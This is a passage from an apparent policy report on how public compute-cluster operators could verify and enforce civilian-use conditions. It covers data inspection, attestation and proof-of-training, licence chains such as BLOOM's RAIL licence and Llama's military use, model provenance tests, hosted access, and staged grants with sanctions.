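A stricter data condition might do more than this result suggests. Kimi K3.1 Pro is built on Kimi K3, so the weights already held whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security in pre-training when the filtering began. Hacking is also unusually close to a skill that developers want. Filtering might do more to weaken an ability that depends on rare facts, such as the exact dimensions of a weapon component, because the model could not easily work them out from other text. A data condition is therefore more plausible for a few specific secrets than for a broad field like defence.

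### Who may look, and what it costs

Operators have very different rights to inspect their users' files, and NERSC claims very broad ones. Under its policy, users have "no explicit or implicit expectation of privacy". The centre monitors the content of all activity on its systems and may open any file without telling the user. It may also keep copies indefinitely and pass what it finds to the Department of Energy, the University of California or the police. If the consortium trained its model there, staff could read the training data, code, test questions and any contract saved in a project folder.

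According to Heim and colleagues, commercial cloud providers typically cannot, by design, keep or inspect customers' code and data. Providers' staff look at customer data only with permission, when legally compelled, or when they need to keep the cluster working properly. Heim and colleagues think it would be unacceptable to give providers direct access just to verify compliance with rules.

The law already makes at least one exception by requiring compute providers to detect and report images of child sexual abuse, as Heim and colleagues mention. Those images are illegal whatever the customer's purpose, so the precedent supports checks for forbidden files, such as classified documents, much better than checks for forbidden purposes.

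NERSC can claim such wide powers partly because its users should have few secrets to lose. It bars health records and other personal information from its machines, and it doesn't allow proprietary results. A European AI Factory that invites start-ups will have users with more to protect. A start-up's choice of training data may be its main advantage over competitors, and a medical company may have promised hospitals that no outsider will see their patients' records. An operator that insisted on reading everything would drive away some of the civilian users the programme exists to help.

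Staff time is just as serious a limit. At 300 tokens a minute, one person would need about 40,000 working years to read the consortium's training data. An operator therefore has to use software to check most of the data and have staff read only the small files that best indicate a model's purpose, such as fine-tuning sets, test questions and project documents. At a cluster with 100 projects a year, two days of reading per project would be realistic, though it would occupy one person nearly full-time.

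A right to inspect also changes what users store. A user who knows that the operator may open any file can keep an incriminating contract on a laptop, since the contract isn't needed to train the model.

### Proving a fact without showing the data

With trusted hardware, the user can prove one fact about a run and keep the rest secret. This relies on attestation, a signed statement by the hardware that a certain program ran on it. Many recent processors have a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that shuts out all other software on the machine, including the operating system. O'Gara and colleagues explain that the device creates two linked keys and keeps one private. It signs its measurements with the private key, and anyone with the public key can then confirm that the measurements came from that device and that nobody has altered them.

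Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, built a working system of this kind for language models from an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100. Applied to a compute cluster, it would work roughly like this:

1. The processor starts a protected virtual machine and computes a hash of its software. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing a single letter in the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from it.
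2. The GPU proves that it is a genuine Nvidia chip running in its protected mode.
3. The virtual machine reads the training data and computes their hash.
4. It trains the model and computes the hash of the finished weights.
5. The processor signs a report that contains all these hashes, including one for the training settings.
6. The operator checks the signature and the software against reference values from Intel and Nvidia. It then compares the hash of the data with the hash of a dataset it has approved.

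If everything matches, the operator knows the program produced these weights from that dataset, without having seen the data or the weights.

Hashing the data is harder than it sounds. A large dataset doesn't fit in protected memory, so the training program keeps fetching records in random order from an ordinary disk, where somebody could swap them after the check. Chantasantitam and colleagues solve this by hashing each record at the moment the program reads it, together with its position in the dataset. They then multiply the results:

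H = h(r₁, 1) × h(r₂, 2) × … × h(rₙ, n)

Here rᵢ is the record at position i, h turns a record and its position into a large number, and the multiplication uses an arithmetic that keeps the product at a fixed length. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the product, so the records can be read in random order without changing H, but substituting a record changes it.

The system added less than 11% to the running time of common heavy operations, compared with the same protected machine without the measurements. It slowed simple passes over data on disk much more. For example, computing statistics for a large collection of books took 577 minutes instead of 332.

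Those statistics are the feature most relevant to what a model is being trained for. The user and the operator could agree on a program that counts documents about weapons, run it inside the protected machine, and have the hardware sign the count. The signature would prove that the program produced that number, but not that the program can recognise a weapons document. Similarly, a matching hash is useful only if somebody has already examined the dataset and found it acceptable. Even with attestation, somebody has to inspect the data, though a trusted third party can do it, or it can be done in advance.

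A consortium that publishes its model's weights may also reveal some of the training text it hid from the operator, however secure the hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, points to a large literature on extracting training data from finished models.

### Re-checking a run afterwards

An inspector can also check a run after it has finished, if the developer has kept the right records. Shavit proposed that developers store a transcript of each run, containing the training data in the order they were used, the settings, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

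1. During training, software built into the chips copies the weights in memory at random moments and records their hashes. This ties the transcript to what the chips really did.
2. The developer gives the inspector hashes of the transcript, and so can't change it later.
3. The inspector picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random.
4. The two sides take the data to a small cluster that both of them trust and that has no outside connection. There they repeat the training from the first checkpoint of each pair and see whether they arrive at the second.
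5. If they do, programs on the trusted cluster examine the data and the model for breaches of the rules, and only the results leave the building.

The match in the fourth step can only be approximate, because tiny hardware differences make the weights of two identical runs diverge. The inspector accepts the segment if the two sets of weights differ by less than a small limit.

The compute needed for the check depends on how many segments the inspector repeats. Suppose the consortium saves 1,000 checkpoints, which divides its 50,000 GPU-hours into segments of 50 hours each, and the inspector repeats 20 of them. That takes 1,000 GPU-hours, or 2% of the original run. If the consortium lied about the data in a tenth of the segments, the inspector has an 88% chance of repeating at least one of those. If it lied about one segment in a hundred, the chance drops to 18%. The consortium also has to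 store the checkpoints. Each one takes about 84 gigabytes for a model of this size if it includes the running averages that training software usually keeps for each weight, so 1,000 would take about 84 terabytes.

Shavit designed the scheme for governments that want to monitor very large training runs on other people's chips, and explicitly left out small-scale training. The operator of a public cluster has an easier task in one respect, because it already knows which chips the consortium used and when. It can copy the weights itself and demand a transcript for every job, so it wouldn't need tamper-proof chips or a worldwide register of chip owners.

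The weak point is forgery, since researchers have found ways to construct false transcripts that pass the original version of the repeat-training check. Shavit left it to future work to find a method that is both efficient and provably hard to fool. However, the developer must hand over the transcript without knowing which tests inspectors will run, so a user who might lose a grant and their reputation might well decide that forgery isn't worth the risk.

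### What worked by 2026

The prototype by Chantasantitam and colleagues is an advance since 2024, when Heim and colleagues judged that providers could not verify such details without seeing the customer's code or data. But the researchers trained a model with only 124 million parameters, and the consortium's is about 56 times larger. A single H100 would need almost six years to complete 50,000 GPU-hours, so any practical system has to cover many chips at once.

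That was still a problem in April 2026, when Ansari reported that protected computing on GPUs did not yet support jobs spread over several chips. Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would. Ansari rated attestation on AI chips and proof of training as needing research and development before regulators could rely on them. The rating looks a little harsh for single-chip attestation, since a prototype existed, but it seems right for pre-training.

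Research from later in the year describes similar obstacles. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that protected computing can slow training substantially, because the hardware has to encrypt and decrypt everything that goes in and out. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a September paper on training with privacy guarantees, reports that it is often impractical to train large models entirely inside the common kind of TEE, which is in the main processor rather than the GPU. *OVIG* (2026) covers the alternatives, reporting that repeating a run exactly is difficult with the optimised software that developers use, and that cryptographic proofs, which need no trusted chip, still require too much computation for routine training of large models.

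Several groups have therefore combined the two approaches, using a small trusted processor to check samples of the work done by an ordinary GPU. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a company that fine-tunes a model for a client records hashes of the intermediate states as it goes, and the client can later have a TEE recompute randomly chosen parts. On a public cluster, the operator would check the user instead, but the method could be much the same. It would also work with the GPUs that clusters already have.

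These tools are closest to being usable for fine-tuning. Chantasantitam and colleagues fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters, more than the consortium's model has, on their single H100. An operator can also learn more about a user's plans from a fine-tuning dataset than from the data used at any other stage. An operator that lacks the resources to verify everything could skip verification of pre-training and ask for an attested dataset for each fine-tuning run.

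Security flaws are a smaller worry on a public cluster than elsewhere. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the hardware from their guarantees, and Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections. Academic users don't have that access, because the machines are in the operator's building. A cloud company that runs its own section of a gigafactory does, so the operator would need to combine attestation with on-site inspections, which Ansari rates as usable now but labour-intensive.

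A public operator may not need trusted hardware if its users are willing to show it their data, because it controls the machines and can compute the hashes itself. Attestation is worth the effort when the user has data that the operator must not see, or when a donor or ministry wants proof that doesn't rely on the operator's word.

### Which purposes a machine could check

Shavit lists several properties that an inspector could establish from a verified training run: the total compute used, features of the data, the training methods, and the model's scores on agreed tests. An operator can enforce a condition automatically if it can be expressed in terms of properties like these.

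| Condition | What a machine could check | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Train only on the approved data | The hash of the data matches the one on file | A forbidden purpose that the approved data also serve |
| Use no export-controlled files | No record matches a list of known files | Rewritten or unlisted material |
| Use no cyberattack material | An agreed scanner finds less than a set amount | Skills the model picks up from ordinary code |
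| Build no model with dangerous abilities | The score on an agreed test stays below a limit | Abilities outside the test, or ones that further training adds |
| Publish the model trained here | The published weights have the same hash as those from the run | Private copies given to someone else |
| Do civilian research only | Nothing directly | The user's intentions and agreements |

The condition on approved data is the most practical because it makes the common rule about keeping to the approved project much more precise. The consortium would submit a hash of its dataset with its application, and the operator would check after the run that the training data matched the hash. Shavit suggests a similar commitment before training, mainly to make forgery harder. The condition does not work for some reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training examples during the run and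 nobody can register them in advance.

These checks prove what happened in a particular run. To show that a user did no forbidden work, the operator has to account for the user's whole allocation. Even if the consortium proves what it did in a run of 49,000 hours, it could have used the remaining 1,000 hours of its allocation to fine-tune a model for the defence contractor. The operator would have to ask for evidence on every job, including failed experiments and tests, which would be a nuisance for researchers who start dozens of small jobs a day. It could exempt jobs below a certain size, but a user could then split forbidden work into jobs small enough to be exempt.

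An operator that wanted to enforce "civilian research only" could replace the phrase with several conditions from the table, such as an approved dataset, an agreed set of tests and a full account of the computing hours. These conditions would stop the consortium from using public computing time to fine-tune on targeting data, which is probably the clearest possible breach, but not from building an ordinary language model at a defence contractor's request.

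## Can a restriction follow the model after it leaves the cluster?

The consortium's 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so anyone with access to the project folder can copy it to a memory stick. Once the copy runs elsewhere, the cluster's operator has no telemetry, job logs or files to inspect, and the person running the model may never have seen the cluster's terms. The restriction remains effective only if each holder of the weights has a legal duty to follow it and somebody notices violations.

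### Passing a condition on

The operator has a contract with the consortium and nobody else. To reach the defence contractor, it needs a chain of promises:

1. The access agreement obliges the consortium to release the model only under a licence that forbids military use, and never to waive that term.
2. The licence binds whoever downloads the weights. It also obliges them to put the same restriction in the licence of any copy or fine-tuned version they share.
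3. Later recipients accept the same terms, as do people who use the model through a recipient's website.
4. Someone has the right to sue a holder who breaks the terms. Normally that is the licensor, here the consortium, so the licence would have to give the operator this right too if the operator wanted to act alone.

None of the six American and Czech operators requires even the first step. A programme that asks for open-source release may make that step impossible. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that the standard definition of open source prohibits discrimination between fields of use. They argue that a licence such as Apache 2.0, which lets everyone use, change and share the work, cannot legally be combined with a separate ban on certain uses. An operator therefore cannot require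 both an open-source licence and a ban on military use.

### Where the chain breaks

Copyright is the reason software licences can bind people who never agreed to them. Copying a protected program without permission is an infringement, and the licence gives permission on certain conditions. Someone who ignores those conditions may have no permission.

A restriction can follow a copied model only if the law protects the model's weights. Henderson and Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that American copyright probably does not cover them. Copyright requires a human author, but the developer chooses only the data and the method, and a training algorithm sets the weights. The weights are also functional, like a procedure, and copyright doesn't protect procedures.

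Henderson and Lemley distinguish model weights from compiled programs, which courts protect by copyright even though they are also long strings of numbers that nobody can read. They argue that a compiler translates code a person wrote, while nobody wrote the weights in any comparable sense. A developer could claim copyright in the small program that loads the model, but users can easily load the weights with other software. No precedent settles whether copyright covers weights, and a court outside the United States might decide differently.

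Without copyright, the developer must rely on contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it. Meta makes people accept its terms before they download its Llama models from the official source. But people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing, as Henderson and Lemley note, and someone who downloads such a copy may never have agreed to the terms. Some American courts also refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying material that copyright doesn't protect, so even a claim against a person who clicked "accept" could fail.

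The agreement between the operator and the consortium is legally much stronger, because it is an ordinary signed contract with a known party that receives valuable computing time in return. If the consortium publishes the model without the required licence, the operator can enforce the contract without proving that anyone owns the weights. Enforcement becomes legally difficult against people outside the contract who download the weights.

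Most released models don't carry a restriction. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in January 2026. They found a stated licence for 85% of the models but an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses, for only 21.2%. Alibaba has published such a policy for its Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the sample. But the models' documentation doesn't mention it, and most of them carry the Apache licence, so a user could reasonably conclude that anything lawful is allowed.

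The wider picture is similar. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) looked at 1.7 million models on the same site, almost 650,000 of which had a licence. Only 12.1% of the licensed models had use restrictions, while 61.5% had a conventional open-source licence. They also ran a free tool that writes restrictive licences. Every licence it produced banned use "for weaponry or warfare", but only 16% included the optional ban on military surveillance. Using a model to summarise drone reports might break the surveillance ban without clearly breaking the weaponry and warfare ban.

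Use restrictions in a model's licence tend to disappear when others build on the model. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from models to the software projects that use them. In 35.5% of these steps, the project replaced restrictive terms with a permissive licence. Projects kept licences written for AI models, which contain the use restrictions, in only 0.4% of cases. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) describes the same pattern between models and the models derived from them. When developers change the licence of Google's Gemma, which lists forbidden uses, they most often switch to Apache or MIT, which have no such list.

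These figures count missing licence terms, not forbidden uses, and most of the developers were probably careless rather than malicious. Either way, the next person to download the model is not told about the restriction.

### BLOOM

BLOOM is the best-known attempt at a restricted release of a model trained on a public cluster. The BigScience project trained this 176-billion-parameter language model on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer operated by the research organisation CNRS. According to GENCI, the French public body for high-performance computing, 30 working groups coordinated by the company Hugging Face built the model between mid-2021 and mid-2022. CNRS's *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever* reports that about a thousand researchers took part.

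BigScience (2022) released BLOOM's weights under its own licence, which has most of the terms an operator would want for passing restrictions on to later users. Anyone who shares the model must include the use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in their own terms, give recipients a copy of the licence, and require their users to comply. Hosting the model on a website counts as distribution. The licence also covers fine-tuned copies and models that imitate BLOOM after training on its output.

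The *BigScience RAIL License v1.0*, as reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, lists 13 forbidden uses, including breaking the law, impersonating people, giving medical advice and predicting who will commit a crime. Military work is not on the list. A defence ministry could lawfully use BLOOM to translate manuals or plan deliveries, but a hospital that used it to interpret test results would breach the licence.

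The enforcement terms are weaker than the pass-on terms. The licence names "the participants of BigScience" as the licensor, so it is unclear which of a thousand people would go to court, and it gives the operator of Jean Zay no role. BigScience reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but it has no technical means of reaching a copy on someone else's computer. The copyright grant is irrevocable, although subject to the licence's conditions, and the only clause that ends anyone's rights concerns patent lawsuits.

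BigScience's partners later adapted the text into a licence for any model. RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* explains that each licensor decides whether to enforce the restrictions, and argues that they deter misuse even if nobody enforces them, because someone always could. That argument is reasonable for a large company with a legal department and a reputation, but much weaker for a user who is anonymous or belongs to a foreign army.

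In *Open RAIL M Unclear*, Mitchell (2023) sketched a stronger licence. It would require later developers to enforce the terms against their own users and report suspected violations up the licensing chain, and it would let victims of misuse enforce the restrictions themselves. The reporting duty would help an operator, which otherwise has no source of information after release, but a developer who had dropped the licence would probably not report anything.

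There appears to be no public record of anyone enforcing BLOOM's restrictions. Henderson and Lemley knew of no model creator that had gone to court over responsible-use terms by December 2024, despite clear evidence of misuse. Image generators were an obvious test case, since their licences almost universally ban non-consensual sexual images and many people made such images anyway. The San Francisco city attorney, rather than a developer, eventually brought a lawsuit over them.

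### Llama and the Chinese military

Meta explicitly banned military use of its Llama models, but researchers linked to China's army used one anyway. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported on a paper from June of that year by six researchers at three institutions, two of which belong to the Academy of Military Science, the army's leading research body. The researchers fine-tuned an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. In another paper, two researchers at a state aircraft manufacturer described using Llama to train airborne jamming strategies.

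Meta told the reporters that any use of its models by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". The reporters noted that Meta had few means of enforcing the policy because the models were public. In 2023, after copies of an early Llama appeared on unofficial pages, Meta tried to recall the model by sending copyright takedown requests. It gave up as the model spread and recipients began to contest the requests, according to Henderson and Lemley.

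It isn't clear how much the Chinese army gained from ChatBIT. The paper didn't specify whether the model was in service, and Pomfret and Pang could not confirm what it could do. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, judged that the model appeared successful in demonstrations of intelligence and mission support. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, was doubtful because the researchers had fine-tuned it on only 100,000 military dialogues.

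Although ChatBIT's results were modest, its small dataset makes enforcement harder. If each dialogue had 500 tokens, one pass through the dataset would take about 3.9 × 10^18 operations, assuming six operations per weight per token. A single H100 at 35% utilisation would finish in a little over three hours. That job is too small for a cluster operator to notice or for a chip-export rule to prevent. Outsiders learned about ChatBIT because its makers published a paper, which a more secretive team would not have done.

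Days after the report, Meta announced its support for American national security uses of Llama, although Fortune (2024) pointed out that the licence still ruled out military applications. Meta did nothing improper, since a licensor can usually permit what its own licence forbids. But this means an operator can't rely on a developer's licence alone. Unless the access agreement forbids waivers, the consortium could publish its model under a strict civilian licence and then sell the defence contractor an exception.

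### Mistral and EuroHPC

A European equivalent would be a company that trained a model on EuroHPC machines and then supplied it to an army. The French company Mistral AI is the natural candidate. In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that lets its forces and several affiliated bodies such as the atomic energy commission use Mistral's models and services, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). The agreement lasts three years, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*.

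The contract shows that a European developer of general-purpose models works for the military, but not that public computing time contributed to that work. To show this, someone would need to know which models the ministry uses and which machines Mistral trained them on. Even if public computing time did contribute, there might be no breach, because EU law probably never limited individual EuroHPC users to civilian work, and it doesn't restrict which customers a company may accept afterwards.

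### Recognising a descendant

Suppose the consortium's licence does ban military use, and the operator suspects that a contractor's product is a fine-tuned copy of the model. The contractor claims to have trained its own model. Researchers have developed several tests for such a claim, which differ mainly in how much access they require.

**Comparing weights** is the most direct way to tell whether one model was derived from another. Developers start training from random numbers, so two models trained independently end up with unrelated weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so the copy stays recognisably close to the original. With many models to compare, researchers can reconstruct which one descends from which. *TokenPrint* (2026) cites several methods of this kind, along with one that compares the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. All of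 them require the suspect model's files, which a defence contractor is unlikely to hand over.

**Testing behaviour** requires only that the tester can send questions to the suspect model. TokenPrint puts 250 fixed questions to each model and records the tokens the model ranks as most likely to come next. It then scores the overlap between two models' lists by dividing the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one. If two lists of ten share six tokens, they contain 14 different tokens, and the overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. A score means little by itself because unrelated models also predict "Paris" after "the capital of France is", so TokenPrint calibrates the scores against pairs of models whose relationship is already documented.

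The signal remained usable when the tester saw only the few most likely tokens, and when someone had compressed the suspect model by storing its weights less precisely. But *TokenPrint* does not claim to identify a model's exact origin, which it says cannot be reliably established from outputs. The method can suggest which family a model belongs to, which may be enough to open an inquiry but not to win a disputed case.

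Tests that rely on a model's exact wording can fail when the contractor adds new instructions or fine-tunes the model's style. *Stemma* (2026) instead reduces each answer to one of a fixed set of choices and looks at which questions lead to which choice. Derived models often inherit these patterns in fine detail, while independently trained models are less likely to reproduce them. *Stemma* separated related from unrelated models more consistently than earlier methods did, across several model families and kinds of adaptation.

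In the method from *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), a tester extracts a fingerprint from the original model and checks whether the suspect model has it too. The tester needs full access to the original but only ordinary online access to the suspect. A cluster operator could ensure full access to the original by keeping a copy of every model trained on its cluster.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents a test whose evidence would hold up best in a dispute. A model tends to remember text it saw late in training better than text it saw early. If the consortium shuffled its data at random, that order should not affect how familiar the documents are to an unrelated model. A correlation between familiarity and the consortium's training order is therefore evidence of descent, and the tester can calculate an exact p-value, the probability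 that a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance. The test can also work on text the suspect model has produced, without any access to the model.

The developer must add a **planted fingerprint** before release by training the model to give an odd reply to a secret phrase. If a suspect model gives the same reply, coincidence is very unlikely. However, further training may remove this behavior, a filter can block strange replies, and the developer may have to reveal the phrase to prove its case.

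| Test | What the tester needs from the original | What the tester needs from the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of weights | The weights | The weights |
| TokenPrint | Answers with lists of likely tokens | The same |
| Stemma | Answers | Answers |
| Prompt-injection fingerprint | The weights | Answers |
| Training-order test | The training data in order | Answers with probabilities, or enough of its text |
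| Planted fingerprint | The secret phrase | Answers |

False alarms are a problem here too if the operator screens many models. A 1% risk of a false match is acceptable for a single suspect, but across 10,000 unrelated models it would produce about 100 false matches. To keep the risk of even one false match near 1%, the operator would have to require a p-value below one in a million for each model. A test with an exact p-value lets the operator set such a limit. With a similarity score, the operator has to estimate the error rate from known examples, which may not resemble the model in dispute.

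Outsiders have sometimes recognised a descendant without any of this. In March 2026, users of Cursor, a company that makes AI tools for programmers, noticed references to Moonshot's Kimi in its new model, Composer 2. Cursor confirmed that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reported, and said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used to make the final model.

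The users were right that Cursor's model derived from Kimi, but this was not a breach. Moonshot's Kimi team said the use was part of an authorised commercial partnership (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). A match shows where a model came from, but the operator would still have to prove that the holder had no permission and was using the model for military work.

Every behavioural test also requires access to the suspect model or its output. Outside testers can realistically get this for a commercial chatbot, but not for a model that an army runs on an isolated network. The tests therefore work worst for military use, which a civilian-only rule is mainly meant to prevent. They would be more useful at a later tender or audit, where a customer can demand access before it pays.

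Operators could make these tests easier, with little extra work, by requiring users to deposit the final weights and a record of the training order as a condition of access. The methods for checking a run already produce that record. The operator would then have its half of the evidence if a dispute arose three years later.

### Keeping the weights on a server

Instead of releasing a model and chasing copies, a developer can offer hosted access, keeping the model on a server and letting people send it requests over the internet. The host can require an account, record the requests, refuse some of them and suspend users who break the rules. It can also change the rules later, whereas the licence on a published model can't be changed for copies already downloaded. For example, OpenAI banned a developer in January 2024 for using its model to imitate a presidential candidate, as Henderson and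 Lemley recount.

An operator that hosts the model regains some of the control it lost when the training run ended. It can also see how the model is used, whereas during training it could see only a model that might later serve any purpose. Because of the dual-use problem, one request to summarise a report looks much like another, but the operator can tell an account that sends ten thousand requests about artillery positions from a hospital's account.

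This requires someone to read or scan the requests, and Henderson and Lemley thought it was unclear how closely providers did so. It also raises the privacy problem again, since a hospital's requests may contain patients' records. People can also use a hosted model's answers to train an imitation, which creates the same problem for the host as a leaked copy, though the imitation may be worse than the original.

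A consortium that kept the weights and offered only hosted access would probably exclude much military use without having to identify it, because armed forces have good reason not to send their questions to a server that a foreign university or public research agency can monitor. The French contract with Mistral, for example, centres on secure deployment on the ministry's own premises or in a private cloud, according to Army Recognition.

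However, somebody has to pay for the server. EuroHPC's 50,000-hour grants last at most three months, while users expect a hosted model to stay available for years. A public cluster could run the model itself, but the chips it used for this would not be available to train the next project's model.

#### The falling cost of running a copy

A published model does not depend on a host in this way. The consortium's 14-gigabyte file fits in the memory of a good gaming graphics card, and compressing it to half a byte per weight would shrink it to 3.5 gigabytes, small enough for an ordinary laptop. BLOOM takes up about 352 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which requires at least five data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Anyone who wanted to run it at full speed in 2022 probably needed a cloud provider, which could have asked about the intended use.

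That obstacle is shrinking because small models have improved. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. The price of a given level of performance is also falling, though estimates of the rate vary widely with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly declines of about 3-fold on one mathematics test and 24-fold on another, as well as an Epoch AI estimate that the price may be falling between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. At 10-fold a year, a question that costs 30 cents to answer would cost 0.3 cents two years later.

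When a model is that cheap to run, cutting off a misuser's access to cloud computing does very little to stop the misuse. A contractor with a copy of a small model can run it on machines it already owns, so no cloud provider has billing records or logs of the work.

#### What hosting costs open science

Keeping weights private would defeat much of the purpose of a project like BLOOM. CNRS presented the release as a way for scientists everywhere to explore how language models work. Researchers need the weights to study a model's internal calculations or adapt it to a language its makers neglected. Published weights also let others repeat an experiment on the same model years later, whereas a host may update its model or switch it off.

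Hosts can also abuse their control. Henderson and Lemley describe companies using their terms to intimidate researchers who were looking for flaws in closed models. One image company threatened to pursue users who infringed copyright while researchers were testing whether its model did so, and it removed the wording after they complained. Partly for this reason, Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators than private terms decide which uses of AI are unlawful. A statute would also bind people who never accepted the terms, though it would be no more enforceable against a foreign army than a licence is.

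Supporters of restricted access reply that there are options between publishing everything and hiding everything. The US telecommunications agency NTIA considered staged release, in which a developer gives progressively more people access as it learns about the risks. The consortium could host the model for the public, lend the weights to vetted laboratories under signed agreements, and publish them later if nothing alarming turned up. With signed agreements, everyone who had the weights would have accepted the terms, at least until a laboratory leaked the file. But the agreements would favour well-connected institutions over a student in a country with no vetted laboratory.

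Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what other models are available. A defence contractor that can't get the consortium's 7-billion-parameter model can download a Qwen model under the Apache licence instead, so withholding the consortium's model would hardly hinder the contractor but would set researchers back considerably. The argument for hosting is much stronger for a model that is clearly ahead of everything already published. A 50,000-hour grant will not produce such a model, but a gigafactory might. EU law favours release in that case, because open frontier models that get free time on gigafactories must be "made widely available".

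## What can an operator do about a breach, and what has happened when operators tried?

An operator can stop a forbidden job in minutes. But once the user has copied the finished model, closing the account does little, and only sanctions that deprive the user of money, reputation or future computing time still have much effect. In the published cases, operators and cloud companies acted firmly when they had clear evidence and the user was weaker than they were. Among stronger users, one government reportedly made its suppliers give up the power to cut it off, and another punished a supplier for insisting on limits.

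### What an operator can take away

Operators reserve broad powers in their terms. NERSC users who misuse its systems can lose their accounts, temporarily or permanently, and their computing time from the Department of Energy. They can also face administrative or legal action. ACCESS lets the organisations that grant access, the centres that own the machines, and the leader of a user's project suspend or end that user's access. Neither policy has a scale of penalties, so a user can't tell in advance whether a breach would mean a week without access or a permanent ban.

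| Sanction | Effect during the run | Effect once the model is trained |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the account | Stops the work at once | Almost none if the user has copied the weights |
| End the allocation | Takes away the unused hours | None if the user has spent the hours |
| Bar future applications | Adds to the threat | Strong for users who will need the cluster again |
| Reclaim money | Adds to the threat | Strong if the contract allows it and the user can pay |
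| Take legal action | Usually too slow to stop the work | Possible damages, but no way to recall published copies |

If the operator discovers the consortium's secret deal with the defence contractor on the day the training run ends, it can't punish the consortium by revoking its compute hours, because none are left. The operator could keep some leverage by holding the weights on the cluster until a final review, but researchers expect to copy their own files freely.

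A ban on future applications does much less harm to a start-up whose founders plan to sell the company in two years than to an academic who will depend on public clusters for an entire career. The ban also has to cover other operators' machines, or the user can apply elsewhere.

Reclaiming money is easier when the user was given money. *Closeout Memorandum* (2021), from NSF's Office of Inspector General, describes a university researcher who spent supplementary grants on things they were not meant for. NSF suspended the award and reduced it by the amount of the supplements. An operator that gave away computing time has no grant to reduce, so its contract would need to set a price for misused hours.

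False statements in an application can be more expensive. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) describes a small company that agreed to pay $1.5 million to resolve allegations that it had falsely certified its eligibility for a research grant. The company had not disclosed that venture capital firms owned most of it. Falsely declaring that a model is civilian could in principle lead to a similar claim, but it is harder to prove what an applicant intended than who owns a company.

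### How large a penalty has to be

The condition p × L > G implies that a penalty that looks severe may deter very little. Suppose the operator has a 10% chance of detecting and punishing a breach, and punishment costs the user €2 million. The expected loss is €200,000, so the threat deters only users who would gain less than that. A user who cared only about money would still accept a secret military contract that earned €1 million in profit.

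A clause that made users repay the market price of their hours would have far less effect. The consortium's 50,000 hours are priced at about $117,500, so at the same 10% chance of punishment, the clause would deter only breaches worth less than $11,750 to the user. The user's ability to pay may also limit the penalty. A start-up with €300,000 in the bank can't pay €2 million, whatever the contract says, although its founders also have reputations to protect.

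In the formula, doubling the penalty deters breaches as much as doubling the chance of punishment, but in practice a larger penalty can lower that chance. An operator can easily write a large penalty into the contract, but staff may hesitate to impose it on doubtful evidence if it would ruin a small research group. If they hesitate often enough, the large penalty deters less than a modest one that the operator actually imposes.

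### Granting time in stages

An operator can also grant the hours in stages and review the project after each one. Suppose it divides the consortium's 50,000 hours into five stages of 10,000, and each review has a 10% chance of exposing a breach. Exposure still costs €2 million.

If the reviews are independent and the consortium breaks the rules throughout, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is

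1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%.

The expected loss rises from €200,000 to about €820,000. The gain also becomes less certain, because the consortium completes the run only if it passes the first four reviews, and the probability of that is 0.9^4, or about 66%. If a half-trained model is worth nothing, the same penalty now deters gains of up to €820,000 / 0.66, or roughly €1.25 million, which is six times the original figure.

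These numbers overstate how well staging works. A reviewer who believes the consortium's cover story in the first month will probably believe it again in the second. If the later reviews only repeat the first, the limit falls back to about €222,000. A half-trained model is also useful to the consortium, which can save a copy and continue training it elsewhere. A user can behave well for four stages and then spend 500 hours of the fifth on forbidden fine-tuning, which only the last review has a chance of catching. Staging therefore works best against long forbidden runs, and the operator should examine something new at each review, such as the fine-tuning data or the test questions.

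Releasing an allocation in stages also makes it easier for the operator to act. The operator has to accuse the user of something to end an allocation midway, but it only has to find the user's report unconvincing to withhold the next 10,000 hours. The user therefore has to supply the evidence, which helps enforce limits on what the compute is used for, since the operator can rarely prove that anyone has broken them.

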